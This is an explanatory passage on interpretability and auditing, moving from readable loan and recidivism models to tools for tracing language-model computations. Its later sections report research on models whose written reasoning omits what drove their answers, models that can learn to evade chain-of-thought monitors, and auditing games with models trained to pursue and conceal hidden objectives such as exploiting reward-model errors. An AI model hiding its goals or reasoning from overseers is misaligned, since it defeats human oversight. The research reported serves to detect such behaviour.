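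The trees that the bank rejected might refuse people with both a missed payment and an income above 150,000. Separate curves could produce that pattern only by lowering the score of everyone with a high income or everyone with a missed payment. The developer can instead add a term for the pair, f(income, missed payments), and display it as a grid. With 23 inputs there are 253 pairs, so the model remains readable only if the developer adds terms for just a few of them.

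### Why might a simple model do as well?

The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. It is named after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If the best loan model misclassifies 1,000 of 10,000 applicants and the margin is half a percentage point, the set includes every model that misclassifies up to 1,050.

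*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out conditions under which a large Rashomon set, the set of models nearly as accurate as the best one, must contain simple models. For example, the best model might be a wiggly curve of repayment against income. If other curves can differ from it somewhat without losing much accuracy, a curve with only three or four steps may be nearly as accurate, but probably not if almost any departure causes mistakes.

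According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), noise in the world makes these sets large. A borrower who will lose their job next year may give the same answers on a loan application as one who won't. No model can distinguish the two, so a more detailed model is little more accurate, and many models perform almost equally well.

Nobody can list every model in the set, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests that the developer try several very different algorithms. If they perform about equally well, the set is probably large. This is only a clue, because the algorithms might all have missed the same pattern.

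A large set of about equally accurate models also helps an auditor who wants a model changed. Two models that are each wrong about 10% of applicants can disagree on up to 20% of them, so the bank's choice of model affects who gets a loan. If another model in the set lacks the fault that the auditor found, the bank can't claim that removing the fault would make its model much less accurate.

### How large are the accuracy differences?

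Angelino and colleagues tested their rule lists on records from Broward County, Florida. Lists that used age, sex and prior offences averaged 66.5% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, which needs answers to more than 130 questions. Lists that left out sex did about as well. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) likewise found that a linear formula with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS.

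COMPAS is not a demanding standard, though. Always predicting "no" would have been right about 54% of the time on the Broward records. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that members of the public, given short descriptions of defendants, were 62% accurate, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Random forests, support vector machines and other standard algorithms are a more telling comparison, and they did no better than the rule lists on the same data.

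COMPAS is opaque because the company behind it keeps it secret, not because it is complex. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could read it if the company published it. The case is therefore stronger evidence against secrecy than against complicated models.

The credit-scoring company FICO ran a public challenge in 2018 using about 10,000 applications for home equity loans, with 23 inputs each. Entrants had to predict who would fall seriously behind on payments and explain the predictions. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead of an opaque one with explanations attached, and won a recognition award. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes how the model groups the inputs into ten small scores, each with its own probability of default, and then combines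 them.

In a later test, the model was 73.8% accurate, compared with 73.2% for XGBoost, a popular method that builds many decision trees, and 73.1% for the best neural network. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that accuracy varied by about two points between batches of test data, so these gaps mean little. Dividing each input into ranges made more difference, raising the accuracy of logistic regression from 69.9% to 73.1% and of XGBoost from 70.9% to 73.2%.

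Other datasets give less support to Rudin. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven tables using macro F1, a measure that gives every category equal weight and equals 1 for a perfect model. The better of logistic regression and a decision tree trailed the best opaque model by 0.015 on one table and by 0.19 on another. The paper's own network, which uses a sparse autoencoder to re-express its activations as features people can label, trailed by at most 0.064. That network may not be as readable as a short rule list. The comparison didn't include additive models, which might have done better than logistic regression and decision trees.

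Additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). They lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs.

A developer can't easily predict which readable method will work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen of them on 216 datasets. Additive models built from trees and a method that searches for short equations were usually best at predicting a number. No method was consistently best on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower will repay. So if a bank tries one readable model and finds it inaccurate, another might still work. The study compared readable models only with one another, so it doesn't show how their accuracy compares with that of opaque models.

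Foundation models for tables could raise the level of accuracy that readable models have to match. Developers train them on many tables in advance, so a bank can supply its past loans and a new application and get a prediction without further training. None of the accuracy figures above comes from such a model, so they can't show whether simple models are still as accurate. Foundation models may also help developers build readable ones. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses them to choose which pairs of inputs an additive model should include.

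### What reading the model doesn't solve

One input to the FICO model is itself a risk score, called External Risk Estimate. The model adds 1.80 points for an estimate below 64 and 1.02 for one between 64 and 70. An auditor can see that dropping below 64 adds 0.78 points, but not why an applicant's estimate was 63, because the estimate is calculated outside the model from other risk markers.

Readable models can also learn from biased records. The Florida rule lists predict new charges, which depend on police and prosecutors as well as on what people do. Like COMPAS, they wrongly predicted new charges much more often for black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues point out that black defendants in the data were younger on average than white defendants and had more prior offences (4.4 compared with 2.6). Anyone who reads the lists can see that they use age and criminal record,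 but people can still disagree about whether those are fair grounds for a prediction.

Even a short rule list can give a misleading reason for a decision. Someone aged 40 with one prior offence reaches the third rule after matching neither of the first two, so their age seems to be part of the reason. But anyone with one prior offence gets a "no", whatever their age. *No silver bullet* argues that people can't reliably find the shortest correct reason by inspecting such models, although software can find it efficiently for rule lists and decision trees.

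Some problems may have no adequate simple model. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if the doctors can't read it. *Stop comparing spells* describes a hypothetical readable model that detects 75% of imminent cardiac arrests and an opaque one that detects 85%. The opaque model would catch 100 more of every 1,000 imminent arrests. The paper responds, in part, that such gaps often exist because nobody invested enough in the readable alternative. Rudin's stronger rule would allow the opaque model here because the readable one is less accurate.

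Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and speech, where the data are raw pixels and sound. One partial solution is a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head. These networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. The user can see which parts the network matched, but the network still learned for itself what counts as similar. Nobody has an equivalent of the three-line rule list for a language model that answers any question.

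### When auditing a complex model works better

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, challenge the idea that regulators should insist on simple models. In their mathematical model, a lender wants the most accurate predictions, while a regulator also has another goal, such as a smaller gap between racial groups. The regulator can understand only a linear summary of the lender's full model, based on a few inputs.

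The regulator can require the lender to use a simple formula with those few inputs. It then controls the whole model but loses the information in all the others. Or it can allow a complex model and dictate the weights in the summary. The lender meets those targets and otherwise predicts as it likes. If both use the same data and errors count by their squares, the second policy is better for the regulator exactly when

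min E[(f − f* − x·β)²] < min E[(f* − x·γ)²]

f is the lender's ideal model, f* is the regulator's, and x is the list of inputs in the summary or simple formula. E means the average over applicants, and each side of the inequality uses the weights (β or γ) that make its error smallest. A short summary has to capture the disagreement between the two models better than a short formula could replace the regulator's ideal model. If the models disagree mainly about postcodes, a few inputs may be enough to show this, even when predicting repayment well takes hundreds.

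The audit should therefore concentrate on the disagreement. An audit for racial gaps should use the inputs that best predict race, because the lender's model could produce a gap through them, whereas a general summary uses the inputs that best predict repayment.

They tested this on about 300,000 American credit files with 518 variables. The simple model was a linear regression on five of those variables. The lender approved anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%.

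| Lender's model | Approval gap between majority and minority applicants, percentage points | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no limits | 4.55 | 0.093 |
| Simple, five inputs | 1.79 | 0.110 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.87 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.04 | 0.103 |

The targeted audit nearly eliminated the gap, and the resulting model was still more accurate than the simple formula. Even the regulator's preferred simple model had a gap of 1.00 and an error of 0.114. In a second test, the regulator cared about predictions in a bad economy. The targeted audit cut the error in those predictions from 0.178 to 0.156, while the regulator's preferred simple model had an error of 0.175.

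These results are stronger evidence against crude limits on complexity than against Rudin's rule. A five-input linear regression doesn't represent readable models well, since the FICO entry used 23 inputs and a curve for each. The rule would also permit the complex model if no readable one performed as well.

The theory also assumes that the regulator knows how its aims differ from the lender's and can work out the right weights for the summary. An audit designed to find racial gaps might not reveal that the bank had recorded blank credit histories as perfect ones. Someone reading an additive model might notice an odd jump at zero missed payments without looking for it. A targeted audit therefore suits known conflicts of interest, while a readable model gives auditors a better chance of finding unexpected faults.

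Rudin's weaker rule would help with either approach, because it would show how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. The loan model's file records only that the 500 trees were "slightly more accurate". The bank was probably right to prefer a formula its staff could explain if the trees would have made 30 fewer mistakes per 10,000 applicants. If they would have made 500 fewer, an auditor should ask whether the bank had tried an additive model.

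## Can anyone see how a language model produces its answer?

Nobody has an equivalent of the three-line rule list for a language model, so to learn how it produced an answer, an auditor has to trace the computation through its activations. This requires white-box access, or at least an interface for reading and changing activations.

For each token in a text, a language model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads the list and adds to the numbers in it. Attention layers copy information from one token's list to another's, for example from "Dallas" to the last token of the sentence. The other layers, called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), consist of neurons that work on one token's list at a time. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary.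 The tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next.

### Reading the activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a concept is present. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read loan applications, and an auditor suspects that the model represents the applicant's sex internally. The auditor runs 2,000 applications through the model, half of them from women, and saves the activations from one layer. The auditor then fits a logistic regression that predicts the applicant's sex from those activations. The result is a formula like the loan model's, but with thousands of weights.

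If the probe correctly predicts the applicant's sex in 95% of new applications, the activations contain information about sex. The auditor has to test the probe on new applications because a linear formula with 5,000 inputs can fit almost any labels on 2,000 examples, even random labels. The probe shows only that the information is there, not whether the model uses it.

The logit lens needs no labelled examples. The auditor takes the list of numbers from a middle layer and applies the model's final step to it, skipping the remaining layers. The output is a ranked list of tokens for each layer, so the auditor can see at which layer an answer first appears. But the method depends on every layer representing things in the same way, and in early layers it mostly produces gibberish.

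*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, introduces a refinement called the Jacobian lens. The researchers measured how a small change at each layer would alter the final layer's numbers, for the same token and all later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. The readout is

softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where h is the activation at the chosen layer, J is the table of averaged effects for that layer, norm rescales the result, W is the model's final table of weights, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Without J, this is the ordinary logit lens.

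When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In some safety tests it listed "fake" and "fictional", and suppressing the activations for those words could bring out bad behaviour that the model hadn't otherwise shown. This supports the worry that good behaviour in a test is weak evidence. However, the lens covers only concepts that match a single token, and its readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

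With a probe, the auditor has to name the concept, and with a lens, the vocabulary has to contain it. A sparse autoencoder produces its own list of candidate concepts. It is a second network, which the auditor trains on activations from a very large amount of text. It turns each activation into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. In the standard version, training minimises

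‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ, where x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ × dᵢ

Here x is the activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. Each fᵢ is the non-negative strength of a feature, and dᵢ is the pattern of activations that the feature stands for, scaled to a fixed length. The constant b is the same for every input. The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets the balance between them. The auditor then labels each feature after reading the passages in which it is strongest.

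The method relies on superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts: Texas as (1, 0), capital cities as (0, 1) and rabbits as (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (0.6, 0.8) could then mean rabbits at strength 1, or Texas at 0.6 together with capitals at 0.8. Both readings reproduce the activation exactly, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first and 1.4 in the second, so the penalty favours rabbits. That will usually be right if most texts involve few concepts at once, but it could be badly wrong for a text about the capital of Texas.

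The penalty also removes faint signals. An activation of (0.63, 0.8) is rabbits at 1 plus Texas at 0.03. With b at zero and λ at 0.1, the total is lowest when rabbits is at 0.97 and Texas is at zero, so the trace of Texas becomes part of the reconstruction error.

Labelling features by hand is slow, so researchers have also trained language models, called activation oracles, to answer questions about activations. The auditor gives the oracle activations from the model under audit in place of words, adds a question such as "What is this text about?", and gets a reply in ordinary sentences. Researchers train the oracle on activations for which they already know the right answer. Anthropic's post on the method dates from 19 December 2025, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of research notices. An auditor can ask an oracle any question, but the answer is the guess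 of a second network that nobody can read either, and language models can write fluent answers with little evidence. An auditor should first try an oracle on activations whose content is known.

### Changing an activation to see what happens

An intervention tests whether the model uses the information that these tools find. The auditor alters an activation while the model runs and compares the output with the original. Ablation sets the activation to zero or to its average. Patching replaces it with the activation from another prompt, and steering adds a chosen pattern to it.

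In the loan example, the auditor could remove the pattern that the probe found for sex and run the same applications again. If women's average probability of approval rises from 0.55 to 0.70 and men's stays the same, the model was using that pattern against women. If nothing changes, the auditor learns less, because the model may hold the same information in another form that the probe didn't detect. A large change can also put the network into a state that no real text would produce. SHAP has a similar problem when it runs a model on impossible applicants.

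### From Dallas to Austin

Attribution graphs combine features with interventions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic was then selling. In one example, the model continued the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have gone from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

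The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but predicts what the MLP neurons will add to the residual stream instead of rebuilding an activation. It uses only a few features at a time, and the one for Haiku had 30 million in total. The researchers then built a substitute for the model in which these features replaced the neurons. They added an error term wherever the features' predictions were off, so that the substitute's output matched the original's exactly on this prompt. They also copied the original's attention patterns, which determine which tokens pass information to which others.

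With attention fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, much as an applicant's score is a sum of contributions from income, debt and missed payments. The contribution of one feature to another is

A = a × w

where a is the strength of the earlier feature and w is the weight of the connection between the two. The researchers calculated these contributions, dropped the ones with little influence on the answer, and merged features with related labels into groups.

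In the resulting graph, the features for Dallas strengthen a group of features for Texas, and the features for the word "capital" strengthen a group labelled "say a capital". Both groups strengthen a third, "say Austin", which raises the score of the token "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to "say Austin", so the model used both the two-step route and a shortcut.

These findings describe the substitute model, so the researchers checked them by intervening in the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital. They then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that stood for California. When they replaced the Texas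 features in the original prompt with these, the model answered "Sacramento".

The last test is the most convincing, because a memorised sentence about Dallas would not produce the capital of California. An auditor could not do anything like it just by asking the model questions.

### How much do such graphs explain?

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that they chose the published examples from their successes. An auditor usually starts from an answer that somebody has complained about, and the method may well give no satisfying insight into that answer.

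Some of the loss comes from the substitute model. Ameisen and colleagues tested it without its error terms on a small 18-layer model, using prompts that the original answered correctly but without high confidence. The best version chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The error terms correct the output for a single prompt, but nobody can interpret them. If an important step falls in an error term, the auditor can see only that something is missing.

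Simplifying a graph loses more information. The default settings remove about nine-tenths of its points and reduce the behaviour it explains by 20%. The simplified graph often still has hundreds of points and tens of thousands of connections, which the researchers then condense by hand into a diagram like the one for Dallas.

The graphs also leave out why attention moves information where it does. In another example, a small model completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly by directing attention.

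A missing feature is hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues examined rhyming couplets written by Haiku, and in about half of the poems they found features for the rhyming word before the model had begun the line. In the other half, either the model hadn't chosen a word in advance or the transcoder had no feature for it. Similarly, an auditor who finds no sign of a postcode in a graph can't tell whether the model didn't use the postcode or the transcoder had no feature for it.

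Even the interventions provide less independent evidence than they seem to. The researchers hold the altered activations in place up to a chosen layer, so some effects in those layers are bound to agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

### Do the features belong to the model or to the tool?

Training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same activations, with different random starting weights, produces two different lists of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared such runs on Meta's Llama 3 8B and found that only about 30% of the features were shared. Two honest auditors could therefore describe the same model differently.

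The labels can mislead too. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a commentator's overview from September 2026, describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection. The overview adds that attempts to use feature maps for practical work, such as detecting lies, generally did no better than simpler methods.

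Researchers can test sparse autoencoders much as Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, by training one on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and checking whether the results look worse. The usual summary scores are often too similar to distinguish the random network from a trained one. Some features of trained models clearly do reflect what the network learned, but an auditor can't establish that from a good average score.

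The simplest alternative is to skip the second network and study the model's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a behaviour can be traced to about as few MLP neurons as sparse autoencoder features. The paper also used neurons alone to study questions like the one about Dallas, and found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state. An auditor who works with neurons doesn't have to train a transcoder or ask whether the features are artefacts of the tool.

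### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers gave up on studying single neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous one in an early image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata helped establish the view that such neurons mix unrelated things, but now thinks it was mostly a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, he argues that the famous neuron detects a V shape found in both cat faces and car fronts. Other neurons start by detecting one thing and come to detect related things during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

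In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model from China with public weights, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and called each half a pole. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

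In 2023, Cammarata's own project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. The rise to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer one. Using modern AI tools and a different standard from the 2023 project, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL.

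A determined reader can find something in common between almost any two pictures, so a description fitted to a neuron after the fact is weak evidence. A better test is whether the description predicts what the neuron will do on new text. Goodfire published such tests in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). AI agents described each neuron in another Qwen model, and a second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Using the descriptions to simulate a removed neuron's activity word by word also undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.

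These results are much stronger evidence than an after-the-fact label, but random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and predictions based on its description miss 5% of those passages and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. In 100,000 passages, they would correctly identify 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires strongly, but also produce 4,995 false alarms. An auditor would need a far more precise description to know when the neuron fires.

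The same paper found that most neuron activity barely affects the model's predictions. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's main group of neurons increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. This makes an auditor's job easier by leaving less to read. Tigges and colleagues still accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning they serve several unrelated functions.

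In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream rather than what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds "John". A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, though these neurons generally represent related concepts.

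In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So if an auditor already has examples of what to look for, a plain probe is probably still the better detector.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also objects, Hindustan Times reports, that even if every label were right, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a dangerous plan when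 it fires together with one for socks, and an auditor couldn't tell this from either label. The interaction in the 500 trees that the bank rejected posed the same problem on a small scale.

Evidence from late 2026 makes it hard to argue that neurons mix too many concepts to be interpreted. Auditors can reasonably start with neurons, particularly when they lack the time or computing power to train another network. But the highest figures come from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in interpretability. These figures also describe neurons one at a time, while an auditor needs to explain an answer that thousands of neurons produced together.

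### The model's own account

An auditor who can see a model's chain of thought can easily follow it without any of these tools, but it may leave out what produced the answer. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 several worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A), followed by a new question. The models then chose (A) more often, and biases of this kind reduced accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks. The written reasoning gave other grounds for the wrong answers and systematically omitted the pattern.

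In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested newer models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the options. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%.

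However, a model can follow a hint like that without working anything out. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) repeated such experiments with harder tasks, in which the model had to write out intermediate steps to misbehave successfully, and the misbehaviour showed in the text. Models could learn to obscure it, but only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against the software monitoring the text.

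*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a broader study by OpenAI researchers, found that most of the leading models tested were fairly, though not perfectly, easy to monitor through their reasoning. Longer reasoning was generally more revealing. Reading the reasoning also exposed more misbehaviour than watching the models' actions alone.

Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about long plans than about quick biases. A model that reads loan applications could give applicants from one postcode lower scores without mentioning it, and the auditor would learn more by changing the postcode and running the application again. The reasoning of future models may also be less revealing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in 2026 that AI agents might now be able to hide their visible reasoning, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii”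 IA influențează temerile*.

Asking a model afterwards how it got its answer is even less reliable. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it did this, it instead described the standard method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

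Researchers can test a model's reports about its internal state by changing that state in a known way and then asking the model about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) did this by adding the pattern for a known concept to a model's activations. It concludes that current models have at least a limited ability to report on their internal states. An auditor with white-box access could run the same test before relying on anything a model wrote about itself.

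### Complete explanations or useful ones?

Some researchers hope eventually to read a network as a programmer reads code, with a description that holds for every input. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call this an ambitious hope and study one obstacle to it. Even if every feature had a correct label, the features would have to share the limited space of the residual stream, so the weights would link features that never occur together or that only interfere with each other. Someone reading the weights might find a strong connection between Texas and rabbits that doesn't help produce any answer.

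Cammarata is more hopeful. He compares interpretability to a crossword, in which each solved neuron narrows the possibilities for its neighbours, and suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about. He also suggests that this may be most of what the field needs, though he calls that idea highly speculative. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with him about neurons but still expects superposition in the residual stream, so the obstacle Turner and colleagues describe would remain.

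Others doubt that anyone will ever get a complete explanation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said in 2024 that, for fundamental reasons, he didn't think people would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, although they might get some interesting clues. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* reports that he hoped instead for systems whose route to an answer breaks down into readable parts. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an otherwise fairly optimistic account of Cammarata's claims, quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, one of the field's founders, raising the possibility that much of a network is "effectively unobservable dark matter".

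Auditors can use a partial explanation to support a claim that something caused an answer, provided an intervention confirms it. The Dallas graph is full of gaps, but the swap to California is good evidence that the Texas features helped to produce "Austin". Similarly, an auditor who understood nothing else in the model could show that a pattern for the applicant's sex lowered women's chances of a loan.

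A partial explanation of a model can't show that nothing else affected its answer. With the loan formula, the auditor could say that nothing outside the three inputs affected any decision, because the formula had no other parts. If Cammarata's figures held for a model with a million neurons, 40,000 to 80,000 of its two million poles would remain unexplained. A fault would be unlikely to be among them if it were equally likely to be anywhere, but faults that have escaped ordinary testing may be more common in the parts nobody can read, and a deliberately hidden rule could well be there.

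## Do auditors with these tools find what is wrong?

In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a language model and test whether auditors can find it without being told what it is. This is a fairer test of the tools than a published success like the Dallas graph, because nobody picks out the best examples afterwards.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game built around reward models. Reward models imitate human judgement, and developers train chatbots to give answers that these models score highly. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47. After training, it exploited the other five too. The errors had nothing in common except that reward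 models supposedly scored the results highly, so the researchers concluded that Haiku had learned to pursue whatever it believed reward models rate highly. They also trained it not to reveal this goal.

Four teams investigated the model, with different levels of access to it and its training data. After an open-ended search, each team received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its root cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the training data, failed.

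The successful teams all found the small part of the training data that described the 52 errors. They could then read the full list of errors or ask the model about them. Several clues pointed towards reward models. For example, the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, and when auditors wrote the start of its answer, it sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models.

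The best-performing team used a sparse autoencoder. In a 90-minute search, one researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features they activated. One of these features was most active on training documents about reward-model errors.

When the researchers entered the same sentence into a search engine that ranks training documents by similarity of meaning, it found the crucial documents as well as the autoencoder had. Until then, they had thought the autoencoder had extracted knowledge that the model was hiding. The autoencoder had an advantage only when they started from a symptom, such as a recipe for a chocolate omelette. Searching for the recipe returned other recipes, but the autoencoder showed that features for reward-model errors were active while the model wrote it. Switching those features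 on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. The researchers already knew the answer when they tried this, so a team that didn't know it might not have made the connection.

The game is weak evidence for giving auditors access to training data, because only one team lacked that access and it may have differed from the others in skill or luck. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. It also points out that a real fault may not come with a small set of documents that explains it.

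*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a copy of the target, built from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B so that anyone could study it. Two methods of prompting the original model to speak in a role other than the assistant's had revealed relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. Both methods almost always failed with the copy. A ready-made sparse autoencoder had a feature that became active when the copy exploited an error. In the ordinary Llama model, however, that feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so an auditor who read only its label might have ignored it. The researchers didn't run an auditing game with the copy, and they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

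### Thousands of audits by an AI investigator

Researchers can restart an AI agent and have it play the same game repeatedly, which people can't do once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent solved the four teams' game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They had also used this game to develop the agent, so these figures may be too high.

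*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for such agents to audit. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. The four models with each behaviour differ in whether they learned it from documents or example conversations, and in how thoroughly the researchers trained them not to reveal it.

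The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one further tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. It investigated each target 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March that chat alone succeeded about 37% of the time and that the best tools passed 50%. They later found a mistake in the training data for some targets, retrained those models and repeated every experiment. The revised results are similar:

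| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A generator of varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A generator of varied conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A generator of varied questions, with the first words of the target's answer supplied | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a generator | 34.5–35.0% |
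| Reports from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three prompting techniques were no better than chat when the investigator had to write its own prompts, but they were the best tools when another model wrote batches of 20 or 100 prompts for the investigator.

The five internal tools, which read or alter activations, helped mainly on easier targets. Among models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against revealing it, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned their behaviour from conversations. When the training against revealing the behaviour was more thorough, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. These averages understate how well the better internal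 tools did, because they include honesty steering, which lowered success in every group. But on the hardest group of targets, nine of the 12 extra tools of any kind did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

### Why good evidence doesn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. They showed each tool's output to a judge that knew the planted behaviour and asked whether the output pointed towards it. Some tools that did well on this test did not improve the investigator's results, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

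One target was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The investigator identified this in one of 16 runs using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, after seeing features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government and asking the target about AI policy. The tool's output didn't depend on what the investigator typed, so the same clues were available in the eight runs that failed. The investigator succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which describe activations in sentences, and in 15 runs each with two of the prompt generators.

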